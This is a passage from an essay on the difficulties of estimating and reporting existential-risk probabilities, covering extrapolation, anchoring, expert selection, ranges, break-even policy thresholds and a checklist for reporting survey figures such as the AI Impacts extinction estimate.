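The second reason is clearest for terrorism, where the data are unusually good. Researchers recorded deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a *power law*, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the line must extend seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and its slope varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over that range, the difference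 in slope changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

To illustrate the fifth reason, titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

Anchoring may be a smaller problem among specialists than among the public. An XPT staff member, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the experts were less affected because most had already formed a view. But a view formed earlier can still be copied from someone else's estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people would anchor too strongly on Ord's numbers.

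In titotal's view, these estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. The eight reasons justify distrusting any precise figure, but they don't show whether the true risk is higher or lower than people say.

### Are the figures inflated?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the leading estimates are too high. His series has covered climate change, biological risks, and Carlsmith's report on AI. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* discusses Ord's argument about engineered pathogens, which is that as biotechnology spreads, the number of people able to use it could grow by a factor of thousands or millions, making it more likely that one of them wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

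That is a reason for the risk to rise, but it doesn't show how high the risk is. Suppose one person in a billion would attempt such an attack. Increasing the number of capable people from 1,000 to a million raises the chance that at least one of them would try from one in a million to one in a thousand, and most attempts might fail. Reaching Ord's 1 in 30 requires estimating what share of capable people would try and how often they would succeed. The XPT's biosecurity experts gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens, which offers Thorstad some support, though Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that leave survivors.

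A publicised hazard's estimate may also be too high because of how the hazard was chosen. Suppose five hazards each carry a true risk of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 97% chance that at least one estimate comes out at 10%, so anyone who picks the hazard with the highest estimate will nearly always pick an overestimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. They also say that scoring rules encourage high answers. Someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally believable does best by reporting the mean, 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four. But that person should also use 2.8% when making a decision, so this effect isn't a bias.

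Thorstad separately objects to how people value a reduction in risk. If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, cutting this century's risk to 19% adds only about five years to its expected future. If the danger ends with this century and humanity then lasts a million years, the same cut adds about 10,000 years. A high risk estimate therefore doesn't by itself make prevention more valuable. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects Thorstad's wider claim that such corrections seriously weaken the argument for reducing existential risk.

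### Who counts as an expert

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the estimates come from a small group of similar people. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of it. Cremer and Kemp think its most influential writers also share unusual values, such as counting a future without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, even if people live well for a billion years. A panel drawn from this group could agree on a probability partly because its members share views about which outcomes would be terrible.

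Cremer and Kemp worry that numbers make judgements about existential catastrophe look scientific, and that frightening estimates can justify dangerous policies. For example, the threat of sudden nuclear war helped to justify giving US presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of researchers, and citizens' assemblies to approve policies before governments adopt them. They cite theoretical work in which a diverse group solves problems better than a uniform group whose members are individually more accurate.

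Their case is strongest for questions of value, such as which futures count as catastrophes and which risks are worth taking. It is weaker for probabilities, because members of the public have no extra evidence about engineered viruses, and the lightning experiment showed how easily the form of a question changes their answers. An organiser can ask a broad group to define the catastrophe and specialists from several fields to estimate its chance. This division matters less for extinction, because nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

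### Ranges, sets of probabilities and scenarios

The simplest alternative to a single number is a range. But when an estimate has several steps, multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together exaggerates the uncertainty. If two independent factors each have a 5% chance of falling below their ranges, the chance that both do is only 0.25%.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, prefers to show the whole distribution of risk. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he considers it more important that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That second result can mislead decision-makers. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%, we probably live in a safe world, yet the overall risk is 3.1%. The distribution is most useful when research could reveal which world we are in before anyone has to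 pay for a remedy.

A panel can also report a set of probabilities without choosing among them. Beard and colleagues review one method that records how far each piece of evidence supports an outcome and how far it supports the opposite, and these two figures need not add to 100%. For example, evidence about human adaptability might give 30% support to humanity surviving the next thousand years and 10% to it not surviving. The other 60% is uncommitted, so the chance of not surviving could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

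Beard and colleagues also recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how likely something is separately from how confident the authors are in the estimate. A panel could report "1%, low confidence" for AI and "1%, high confidence" for a well-studied hazard, and readers would know which figure is more likely to change.

Scenarios can leave out probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk, opens with an exercise from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The programme described a bomb that spreads contamination and asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, but not how likely the bomb was. Such an exercise can show whether an organisation would cope with a disaster, but not how much it should spend on preparing for that disaster instead of another.

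Scenarios can also help people who refuse to give a probability. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and at first they disputed that it could happen. He then asked what properties such a disease would need, and only one still called it impossible. But a vivid scenario can make an event seem more likely than it is.

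### When the disagreement matters

Often the most useful question is how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost:

break-even risk = cost / (relative reduction in risk × loss from the catastrophe)

Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or about $125,000 for each person alive, and is considering two policies that would each cut the risk by a tenth. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost $100 billion, and a long pause in AI development would cost $5 trillion. One adviser puts the risk each policy addresses at 1%, and another puts it at 20%.

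| Policy | Break-even risk | Net benefit if the risk is 1% | Net benefit if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0.1% | $0.9 trillion | $19.9 trillion |
| Pause | 5% | −$4 trillion | $15 trillion |

Both advisers can support screening without settling their disagreement, because screening is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%. They do have to settle it to decide on the pause, and pooling their estimates won't help much because the result depends on the method. The arithmetic mean is 10.5%, which is high enough to justify the pause, while the geometric mean of odds gives 4.8%, which is slightly too low.

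Treating 1% and 20% as a set gives no clear answer either. A government that adopts a policy only if it lowers the expected loss at every probability in the set would reject the pause. One that minimises its worst expected loss would accept it, because at 20% the expected loss is $200 trillion without the pause and $185 trillion with it, including the cost of the pause. Under this cautious rule, the decision depends only on the most pessimistic adviser's estimate.

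The break-even threshold also depends on how well the policy works. If the first adviser thinks screening would cut the risk by only 0.5% of its value, the threshold rises to 2%, and screening is no longer worth its cost at a risk of 1%. The monetary value of a catastrophe is also disputable, but halving it only doubles the thresholds, to 0.2% and 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They want governments to choose policies that are useful across a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is too strict, because it would rule out a cheap measure whose only benefit is reducing the risk, even if a 0.1% risk were enough to justify its cost.

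### What to report with the figure

People lose track of a figure's conditions as they repeat it, and critics make this mistake too. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and then gives its deadline as 2030. The lightning experiment gave 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes, which titotal quotes and then repeats as 1 in 30 million, the figure for AI alone. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists keep reporting Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, though it also covers other existential catastrophes.

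Anyone publishing an estimate should therefore report the event, time window, condition, assumed response, panel, response rate, pooling rule, spread and date. The table applies this standard to a common summary of the AI Impacts result, "AI researchers see a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction".

| Item | In the short version | In the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
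| Time window | Missing | No deadline in this version of the question |
| Condition | Missing | None, so the figure allows for AI progress stalling |
| Assumed response | Missing | Not specified |
| Panel | "AI researchers" | 1,321 people who had published at leading AI venues |
| Response rate | Missing | 15% for the whole survey |
| Pooling rule | Missing | Median |
| Spread | Missing | Mean of 16.2%; lower quartile probably about 1% |
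| Date | Missing | October 2023 |

The short version omits seven of the nine items and describes the event too narrowly. A careful writer could fix most of these problems using the published survey. To give the event a deadline, the writer could quote the version of the question put to 655 other people, which covered the next 100 years and also had a median answer of 5%.

We can't tell what response to the risk each expert assumed. One may have expected strict regulation and another none, and both could have answered 5%. This is especially awkward for AI, as a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains, because companies try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers who want products that work. That makes it hard to describe a future in which nobody is reducing the risk.
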